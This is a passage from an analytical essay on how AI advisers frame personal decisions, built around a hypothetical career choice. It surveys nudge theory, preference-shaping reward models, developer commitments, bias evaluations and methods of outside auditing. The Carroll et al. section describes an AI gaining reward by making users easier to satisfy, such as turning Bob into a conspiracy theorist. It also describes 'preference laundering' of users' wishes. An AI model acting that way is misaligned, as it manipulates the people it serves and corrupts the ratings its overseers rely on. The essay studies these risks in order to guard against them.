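The main difficulty is that a frame may help form the preference by which Ruth later judges it. In Sunstein's example, Mary prefers whichever health plan she starts out in, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with generous cover, so both defaults pass the test of approval. If the question about regret leads Ruth to open the shop, she may come to love working for herself. If the question about what she would give up keeps her in her job, she may come to value her free evenings. Two companies could therefore steer her in opposite directions and each cite her later approval.

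Sunstein concedes that someone choosing between Mary's two worlds needs some independent analysis of her welfare, but he thinks her judgement still limits what a designer may do. If a cafeteria puts salads at the front and a customer who used to enjoy heavier lunches dislikes the salads, the nudge has failed. This test works well for lunch, because she can go back to burgers the next day. Ruth might need years to find out whether she likes running a shop, and by then the freight company may not rehire her.

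In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, the economist Sugden (2017) doubts that approval is stable. He takes up another of Sunstein's examples, in which a doctor advises Thomas to have an operation and stresses what he could lose without it. Thomas agrees and is content. But shortly before surgery, he might look at a medical website that uses the opposite frame and wish he had refused. Sugden argues that if Thomas's judgement depends on the frame, we can't use it to decide which frame he should get.

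The problem is worst for what philosophers call transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines these as experiences that teach you what they are like, which you could not have learned otherwise, and that change you personally, for example by changing your core preferences. One of its examples is falling in love for the first time. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the standard gives no single answer for such decisions, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think measures of welfare might settle the matter, but acknowledge serious questions about whether we can compare such different lives. Opening a shop won't transform everyone who does it, but it may well change what Ruth wants from a working day, and she can't fully know in advance what it is like.

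One response is to look for preferences that the frame didn't create. Hausman doubts that people have the stable, "purified" preferences this would require, though he doesn't think every choice depends on the frame. A long-standing vegetarian is unlikely to order a steak, whatever the menu looks like. But her choice among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might have been different if the menu had used another font. He also describes a friend who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a party and regrets it the next morning. Hausman points out that the regret may not reflect her real preference, since she could be a repressed epicure who hasn't yet shaken off an ascetic upbringing. An AI is no better able to tell whether the real Ruth is the cautious one or the restless one.

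Hausman would rather judge nudges by rules of thumb about what is usually good for people, such as the rule that fruit is a healthier dessert than mousse. Hardly anyone would dispute that people should know how long their savings will last before they resign, so a rule like this gives the AI a good reason to bring up Ruth's savings at some point. No such rule supports Owen's preference for steady jobs.

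### Preferences over the long run

Years of conversations might change what Ruth cares about, even if a single one would not. Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, makes this point about cafeterias. Hiding the burgers in a corner for one day won't change anyone's taste for them, but if a law made that layout permanent and some people never ate anywhere else, their tastes would probably adapt to it. He calls this preference architecture, and thinks it is often as inevitable as choice architecture.

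This creates a dilemma for Thaler and Sunstein, who want to help people reach their own goals without choosing those goals for them. If the inevitability of influence justifies steering people's choices for their own good, it seems to justify steering their goals too. Thaler and Sunstein would then have to either accept steering goals or stop using inevitability to justify steering choices. Kniess quotes Sunstein's worry that choice architects "might be engineering the very judgment from which they are claiming authority".

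Kniess's solution depends on how firmly people hold their preferences. He would have governments favour "primary goods" such as health and wealth, which are useful whatever else someone wants, when a preference is malleable. When it is robust, they should generally respect it, provided that it is compatible with fair institutions and that satisfying it won't cause people to lose primary goods later. That may be a reasonable guide for a health ministry, but in Ruth's case it seems to favour the job with the higher salary simply because she hasn't made up her mind. Kniess also accepts that primary goods can conflict and that people rank them differently. He leaves those conflicts to democratic debate, but there won't be a democratic debate about how much Ruth's independence is worth.

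### Rewarding an AI for satisfied users

The designers Sunstein describes mean well, but an AI could end up shaping preferences because its training rewards it for doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose evaluation of the AI's actions depends on a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so a designer who wants the AI to satisfy this person has to choose which θ to use when evaluating those actions. Three of the eight options they compare correspond roughly to consent, acceptance and approval. In the formulas, R is the person's evaluation of the AI's action at time t, and the AI maximises the expected total.

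| Whose judgement counts | Objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start (θ₀) | Σ R(θ₀) | It can lock people into preferences they would have outgrown. |
| The person at each moment (θₜ) | Σ R(θₜ) | The AI can gain by making people easier to satisfy. |
| The person at the end (θ_H) | Σ R(θ_H) | Nothing counts against an influence that the person ends up liking. |

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the middle row with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one the AI shows him at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is zero after two and +100 after three, so an AI that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. Judging every step by Bob's final preferences is worse still, because then even the first conspiracy theory counts in the AI's favour. They call this "carte blanche"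 for influence, and they think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles it, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

Relying on what the person wants at the start isn't safe either. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him after he had come to hate it.

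Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter test, "unambiguous desirability", under which the person must rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. Ruth would have to rate the AI's frame at least as highly as no AI whether she became a contented shop owner, became a contented employee or was still undecided. Asking her to check her savings balance might pass, but a frame that changes which of these she becomes probably wouldn't. Carroll and colleagues admit that the test may permit only inaction, which in Ruth's case favours the freight company.

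These toy models show what an objective would reward, not how often real products behave this way. A later paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), raises the same worry and uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that seems to serve a user's wishes while gradually replacing them with its own objectives. Personalisation makes this easier, because a system that has detailed information about Ruth can also identify which framings will overcome her resistance. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which an assistant keeps serving a user's past preferences after the user or society has moved on. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that developers should measure and govern how AI influences the way preferences form, instead of asking only whether it satisfies them.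 If so, a high satisfaction score can't by itself show that Ruth endorses the AI's framing.

### Endorsing a rule in advance

Ruth could avoid part of the problem by endorsing general rules instead of single frames. Kniess borrows an idea from Rawls, who imagined people agreeing on principles of justice without knowing their own goals in life, so that nobody could choose principles that favoured themselves. A rule about framing has a similar advantage if Ruth agrees to it before she knows which option it will help. Examples are "give me every probability both ways" and "raise the best objection to whatever I seem to prefer". If she later approves of the shop, she can't have adopted the rule to reach that answer. "Ask about my savings first" lacks this advantage, because she can predict that it favours the job. She may still want that rule, but she would then be choosing which option to favour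 as well as how to reflect.

She could also give standing instructions at a calm moment, as she did on that Sunday. Kniess mentions Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast. But a person may later change her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and help her order some. The calm instruction isn't always the wiser one. On a Sunday, Ruth may have forgotten how miserable the office makes her, and she may have good reason to be angry on Thursday. A sensible compromise would let her cancel the instruction at any time, effective the next morning, and have the AI ask every few months whether she still wants it.

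It's unclear how many people want to bind themselves like this. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that this sets a low bar, and that the question began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would look instead at how many people use tools such as the "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their own accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if a different person pressed it every time, that would be about 6% of users in a year. Some of the others presumably don't have a problem, but some who need the button most may be the least likely to press it.

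Ruth could go further and choose the frames herself. Samuli Reijula and Ralph Hertwig call this self-nudging, which means arranging your surroundings to influence your own behaviour, such as by keeping the biscuits on a high shelf. If Ruth knows that she gets carried away, she might ask the AI to describe the shop's first year as a pay cut. Hausman and Welch's complaint about imposing one's will on another doesn't apply when Ruth chooses the frame. But she has to know what the frame does, and she will probably learn that from the AI.

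### Asking again under the opposite frame

The AI can check whether Ruth's approval depends on the frame by asking her again under the opposite one. Bang, Shu and Weber did this with 226 people and four framing problems in *The role of perceived effectiveness on the acceptability of choice architecture* (2018). In the disease problem, 88 people gave different answers under the two wordings. The researchers then told them the wordings were equivalent and asked whether they wanted to change an answer. Only 46 of the 88 did.

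The other 42 may have thought the wording gave them a good reason to answer differently, or they may just have wanted to finish the survey. Either way, a designer who used only one wording would have weak evidence of endorsement, since they would have given the opposite answer just as sincerely under the other wording. If Ruth gives the same answer both times, the designer has more reason to rely on it, though she may only be trying to look consistent. The method also works best soon after the decision. Once she has run the shop for three years, a new frame can't undo how those years have changed her preferences.

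### Where can the regress stop?

Any wording the AI uses to ask for Ruth's endorsement is also a frame. "Would you like help avoiding a rash decision?" will probably get more agreement than "Would you like me to slow you down?", although both could describe the same setting. If she needs to endorse that wording too, the AI has to frame another question to ask her, and so on without end.

In practice the influence usually shrinks at each step. Suppose the question about savings leads five more users in every hundred to stay in their jobs, and the friendlier description of the setting leads ten more in every hundred to turn it on. If those ten are typical users, the description changes 0.5 decisions per hundred users (10 × 0.05). Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults have an average effect of about 27 percentage points, so turning the setting on by default would change about 1.35 decisions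 per hundred users if it had the same effect. Both numbers could be higher, because the question may be more likely to sway people who go along with a setting.

So a designer can reasonably stop when rewording the request no longer makes much difference to what users choose, provided that nobody selected the remaining wording for its effect and that users can change their minds later. A stricter standard would require a preference that nothing had influenced. Kniess imagines a defender of existing preferences who replies that if outside influence made our goals inauthentic, no goals would be authentic. He doesn't think this reply settles what governments may do, but it is a good reason not to expect Ruth to endorse the framing of every choice about framing.

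### Do people accept frames they know about?

Bang and colleagues also asked people how glad they would be about changes such as smaller plates in a buffet, or calling an airline's carbon charge an "offset" instead of a tax. Most ratings were above the middle of a seven-point scale, but they depended heavily on the designer's apparent motive. Changes that people thought were motivated by concern for health averaged 4.66, compared with 3.72 for those they thought were motivated by money. A company that wants endorsement therefore has a reason to advertise good intentions even if it has none.

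People also thought that the changes would influence others more than themselves. In the first of the two studies, they rated the effect of an organ donation default on their own behaviour at 3.19 out of 7 and its effect on other people at 5.12. Someone who agrees to a frame because she expects it to work only on others hasn't really consented to being influenced by it. Sugden similarly suggests that when large majorities in polls support nudges towards healthier living, they may think the nudges are good for everyone else and accept them as a minor burden on themselves. The gap between the ratings for self and others was smaller when people had answered under both frames instead of reading a description of the effect. So before Ruth turns on the question about savings, the AI would do better to let her try both openings than to show her a statistic.

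Telling people about a frame removes the concealment that some philosophers treat as the defining feature of manipulation, but it may not remove the frame's effect. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviewed 61 studies of defaults published up to April 2020. Only four compared disclosed defaults with undisclosed ones, and most of those found similar effects. In one, people gave an average of €1.82 to a climate fund when there was no default and €2.95 when the default was €8. They gave about €3 when they were also told that the default might influence them, or that it was meant to encourage higher contributions.

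Bang and colleagues likewise conclude that disclosure doesn't make framing less effective. Their evidence is weaker because they explained the frames after people had answered, so they showed only that many people don't revise an answer they have already given. In Fisher, Feng and colleagues' study, noticing a chatbot's slant didn't seem to protect people from it either, but nobody had told them about the slant in advance.

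The donors knew what the €8 was for, could have typed another number, and gave more anyway. Some may have agreed that the fund deserved more, or taken the figure as useful advice. But an effect that survives disclosure doesn't prove they consented to it, because knowing about an influence doesn't always let you escape it. In a familiar visual illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them, and Bang and colleagues expected frames to work the same way. Ruth might know exactly why the AI is asking about her savings and still be unable to stop thinking about them.

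We can't tell from an equal average which of these happened. Lemken suspects that a disclosed default sways different people than a hidden one does. If the hidden default sways people who aren't paying attention and the disclosed one persuades people who agree with its purpose, only the second group has endorsed the default.

A company could learn more by requiring a random group of users to choose between the two openings. It would let them try both, explain what each tends to do, and have them pick one before the conversation starts. If nearly all of them picked the question about savings, the company could be fairly confident that its users accept the question's influence. If half of them picked the other opening, then many of the people who stay in their jobs after hearing the savings question and a disclosure of its influence may have known about that influence but failed to resist it.

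## How could outsiders check how an AI frames decisions?

A company that lets its users try two openings can learn whether they accept its framing, but everyone else has to trust its report of the result. Ruth can't check for herself because she sees only one version of the conversation. The company can compare thousands of conversations, but it may profit from any bias it finds. Even an honest designer may misjudge her own work, since a frame tends to look neutral to someone who shares the opinion behind it. A consumer group, university or regulator would need a way to examine the framing without relying on the designer's good faith.

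### Power that nobody controls

*The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) gives a reason to want such checks even when the designer means well. Schmidt uses the term "alien control" for a relationship in which one party has the power to influence another's life and the other doesn't control that power. The idea comes from republican political philosophy, especially from Philip Pettit, for whom being free means not being subject to someone else's uncontrolled power. On this view, power can make people unfree even if nobody uses it. A company that could steer a million career decisions, with nobody able to stop it, would have alien control over its users even if its AI asked only fair questions.

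Interference that you control doesn't impose someone else's will on you. In one of Pettit's examples, a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the sweet cupboard, and can have it back at a day's notice. She limits what he can eat, but he controls the arrangement. If he had given up the key for good, he would have consented to the arrangement but lost control of it. Ruth is in a similar position if she accepts an AI's terms of service and can't find out or change how it frames her choices.

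Schmidt argues that people can control inconspicuous nudges without noticing each one as it happens. A "watchful person", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Luc Bovens, must be able to detect a nudge with reasonable effort and understand the intention behind it. Few drivers could explain how safety regulations shaped their cars, for example, but they could find out. Schmidt thinks citizens also need the power to change what they find, which requires elections, checks on officials, and organisations with the expertise to question officials on everyone's behalf.

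He concedes in a footnote that framing may be harder to spot than other nudges. A diner who pays attention can see that the salad is at the front, but Ruth couldn't see a question the AI didn't ask, however closely she watched. An organisation that held hundreds of conversations with the AI might notice the omission.

### From governments to companies

Schmidt thinks companies usually fail both tests. They rarely explain their marketing, and they answer to shareholders more than to customers. So he wants public policy to limit their power to nudge, for example by requiring stricter default privacy settings or adding traffic-light labels to food whose packaging makes it look healthy.

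One objection is that Ruth, unlike a citizen, can switch to another company. Schmidt answers that customers who leave rarely tell a company what to change, and that customers can't easily control nudges they can't see. Companies also profit from nudges that work, and the product that keeps Ruth undecided fits this pattern fairly well.

Schmidt's suggestion that governments should require beneficial nudges applies less well to reflection aids. Officials can defend smaller drink containers on grounds of health, but a ministry that made career advice favour steady jobs would only replace the company's judgement about Ruth's life with its own. Schmidt expects public debate to filter out nudges that rest on a highly particular idea of a good life, presumably including this one. His argument that outsiders should be able to inspect and contest the framing, whoever chose it, is more useful for reflection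 aids.

### When no two users see the same thing

Koralus thinks personalisation makes inspection much harder. The public can argue about a warning label that appears on every bottle of a sugary drink, but if only some customers see it, people lack the shared experience they would need to object together. At the extreme, an AI nudges each person differently and people know only that it "may contain nudges in the public interest". He compares this to the cookie banners on European websites, which give the public very little control.

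Schmidt is more hopeful about personalised nudges, because people who choose their own defaults gain more direct control. The disagreement is partly about who does the personalising. Ruth knows about the change if she asks for blunt questions about money, but she may not know if the AI infers from her messages that she is anxious and adjusts its questions, and nobody else will have seen the same questions.

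Koralus's alternative is an AI modelled on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students have faced the important questions rather than trying to win them over. The AI would help users reach "erotetic equilibrium", where their judgement would survive any question from an appropriate range. For example, someone in a hurry might order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would probably choose the same after long reflection. If they saw a large banner showing the most popular dishes, they might make a choice that reflection would overturn. Ruth's decision to resign would be in equilibrium if she would stand by it after considering the pension, the rent, her partner's worries and anything else a sensible person would ask about.

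The questions would come from what Koralus calls inquiry complexes, structured sets of questions that a community of truth-seekers has learned to ask about a subject. Users would own their systems, keep their conversations private and choose which communities to draw on. In Pettit's terms, Ruth would control the system's influence on her.

The system would still frame her decision. Koralus says that a tutor's own view guides which questions the student explores, even though the student may answer differently. A community of shop owners and a community of pension advisers would probably ask Ruth different things, and she would have to choose between them before she knew what each would leave out. The system would also have to order the questions and drop many of them, since Koralus wants it to spare users effort. He accepts that asking questions guarantees nothing, because a sophist can ask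 them too. The user is protected by the system's aim of helping her reach a judgement she would stand by, and outsiders would have to check that aim as well.

The privacy he wants makes checking harder. Auditors couldn't and shouldn't read Ruth's conversations, so they would have to hold their own conversations with the AI and judge its replies by some standard.

### What developers have promised

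Outsiders could compare how an AI frames decisions with what its developer says it should do. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It should give balanced information on contested questions and encourage independent thinking. The constitution treats any influence that Claude would be reluctant to disclose as a warning sign. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adds more specific aims for political topics, such as describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise.

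OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a principle that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several later revisions, up to August 2026, and mention no change to that rule. The version of October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also rules out using the models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only explicit instructions can override. It also repeats two pledges about the company's own conduct, which appear in the table below with other commitments from both companies. (A system message is a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation starts.)

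| Commitment | Company | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Not steering users with an agenda | OpenAI | Aim |
| Never using system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Aim |
| Optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site | OpenAI | Aim |
| Not exploiting psychological weaknesses | Anthropic | Means of influence |
| Representing several perspectives where there is no consensus | Anthropic | Content of the reply |
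| Preferring neutral terms to loaded ones | Anthropic | Content of the reply |
| No rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" | Anthropic | Effect |

Only the last of these is directly about effect, and "unduly" leaves room for argument about how much is too much. That is understandable without a baseline. But outsiders can't easily check promises about aim. Owen would break OpenAI's rule against steering by asking a question that Nora could ask without breaking it, because their aims differ.

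Many of the detailed commitments also concern politics, not careers, and they don't apply to every product. Anthropic says businesses building on Claude through its programming interface needn't follow its political standards, and OpenAI's pledge about system messages covers only its own products. A bank could build an assistant on either company's model and add its own instructions, so auditors need to test the product Ruth actually uses.

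Publishing the rules helps because people can then argue about them. OpenAI reports that it has changed many parts of the Model Spec in response to public feedback, although its own staff approve the final text. By Schmidt's standard, the public can contest these rules but doesn't control them.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the spec perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, compared their behaviour with their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Both models are now old, but the audit shows that outsiders can test written rules without a developer's help.

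### Swapping the sides

The most developed tests of even-handedness concern politics. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained requests from opposing sides, such as for persuasive essays supporting the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

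Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All six models date from 2025. The comparison is slightly uneven because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic has found that system prompts can make a noticeable difference.

A model can do well on this test by being equally one-sided in both directions. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but did so in only 46% of its replies. That may be fine when someone asks for a persuasive essay. But if Ruth's AI argued equally well for whichever option each user already preferred, it would treat users even-handedly without helping her check her own thinking.

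Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, which is a worry. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The two models could still share a blind spot, and they sometimes applied different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

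For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), staff wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. The GPT-5 thinking model then graded each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering its own political opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Older models scored as high as 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Replies to neutral or slightly slanted questions showed little bias, while replies to charged questions showed more, especially liberal ones.

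OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't show how often political replies are biased. If one reply in a thousand were political, almost 10% of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

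### A mirrored test for Ruth

A consumer group could adapt this method to career advice. It would write two messages containing all of Ruth's figures, differing only in whether she leans toward opening the shop or staying in her job. It would send each message 200 times, each time in a new conversation. Readers who hadn't seen the messages would record whether the AI's first question brought up a reason for the shop, a reason for the job or neither.

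- **Measure:** the share of first questions that challenge Ruth's inclination, by bringing up a reason for the other option.
- **Comparison:** that share when she is inclined to open the shop, against the share when she is inclined to stay.
- **What counts as a lean:** a gap of more than ten percentage points, a threshold the group sets in advance. With 200 conversations per message, chance alone would produce a gap that large no more than about one time in twenty.

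Suppose the AI challenges her 70% of the time when she favours the shop and 30% of the time when she favours the job. The 40-point gap means the AI leans towards the job. If both figures were 70%, it would be argumentative but wouldn't lean either way. If both were 30%, it would have the separate fault of mostly going along with whatever she already thought.

The company might reply that resigning is harder to undo than staying, so it deserves more scrutiny. The group could test this defence with another pair of messages, in which Ruth already runs the shop and the freight company has offered her the job. An AI that is cautious about change and an AI that prefers steady jobs would then behave differently:

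| Ruth's position | Challenges if the AI prefers steady jobs | Challenges if the AI is cautious about change |
|---|---|---|
| Has the job, inclined to open the shop | 70% | 70% |
| Has the job, inclined to stay | 30% | 30% |
| Has the shop, inclined to keep it | 70% | 30% |
| Has the shop, inclined to take the job | 30% | 70% |

The company could defend some caution about change, especially if it told users. A preference for steady jobs would be much harder to defend in a product that offers to help people think. The mirrored case isn't an exact match, however, because someone who already runs a shop knows things about it that Ruth can only guess.

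This test covers only the first question, so it would miss an AI that opened fairly and leaned later. (Anthropic's test has a similar limit, since it grades one reply to one short prompt.) An AI that never suggested going part-time would pass, because it would leave that option out of every version. The invented Ruth has no history with the product, while the real Ruth might have months of conversations in its memory. If the group published its exact messages, a developer could train its model to handle those and little else. A gap isn't always a fault, because a good adviser should challenge one option more often when the facts strongly favour the other.

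### Comparing what people decide

A mirrored test measures what an AI writes, which people may ignore. To measure how the AI influences their decisions, researchers need a randomised trial. They could recruit volunteers who are thinking of leaving their jobs, give half of them the product's usual opening and half an alternative, and ask six months later who had resigned. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between resignation rates of 40% and 45%, they would need about 1,500 people in each group.

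Outsiders can recruit volunteers, but they usually can't change the opening question in a company's product. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own chatbot, but it wasn't a product that people already used. A trial of the real product needs the company's cooperation or a regulator with the power to demand it.

The product may also change before the trial ends. OpenAI lists five updates to the style or tone of ChatGPT's Instant models between late January and late May 2026. One was meant to put "the most important info upfront" more reliably, and the order of information is part of its framing. A six-month trial that began that January would have averaged the effects of several versions of the product. A mirrored test takes days, so auditors could repeat it after every update and use the longer trial only for leans that persist.

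Even a perfect trial would show only whether one frame leads to more resignations than another, not which frame is fairer. The totals could also be equal even if the choice of frame changed individual decisions. Nor would a trial reveal the designer's aim, since Nora and Owen would get identical results on both kinds of test.

To tell the two designers apart, auditors would need records of which wordings each considered, what they measured and why they chose as they did. Schmidt's standard of transparency supports asking for these records, since it covers a nudge's purpose as well as its existence and still applies once the nudge is in use. If Owen's records ranked every wording by how many users stayed in their jobs, that would settle the matter. Records that mentioned only clarity would be weaker evidence, because a designer who expects an audit can be careful about what she writes down.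 Auditors could then look at what happened after each revision. If the AI's responses still leaned towards staying in the job after five rewrites, the cause might be the model's training rather than anyone's intention, but the company would have to explain why it had kept releasing versions with that lean.
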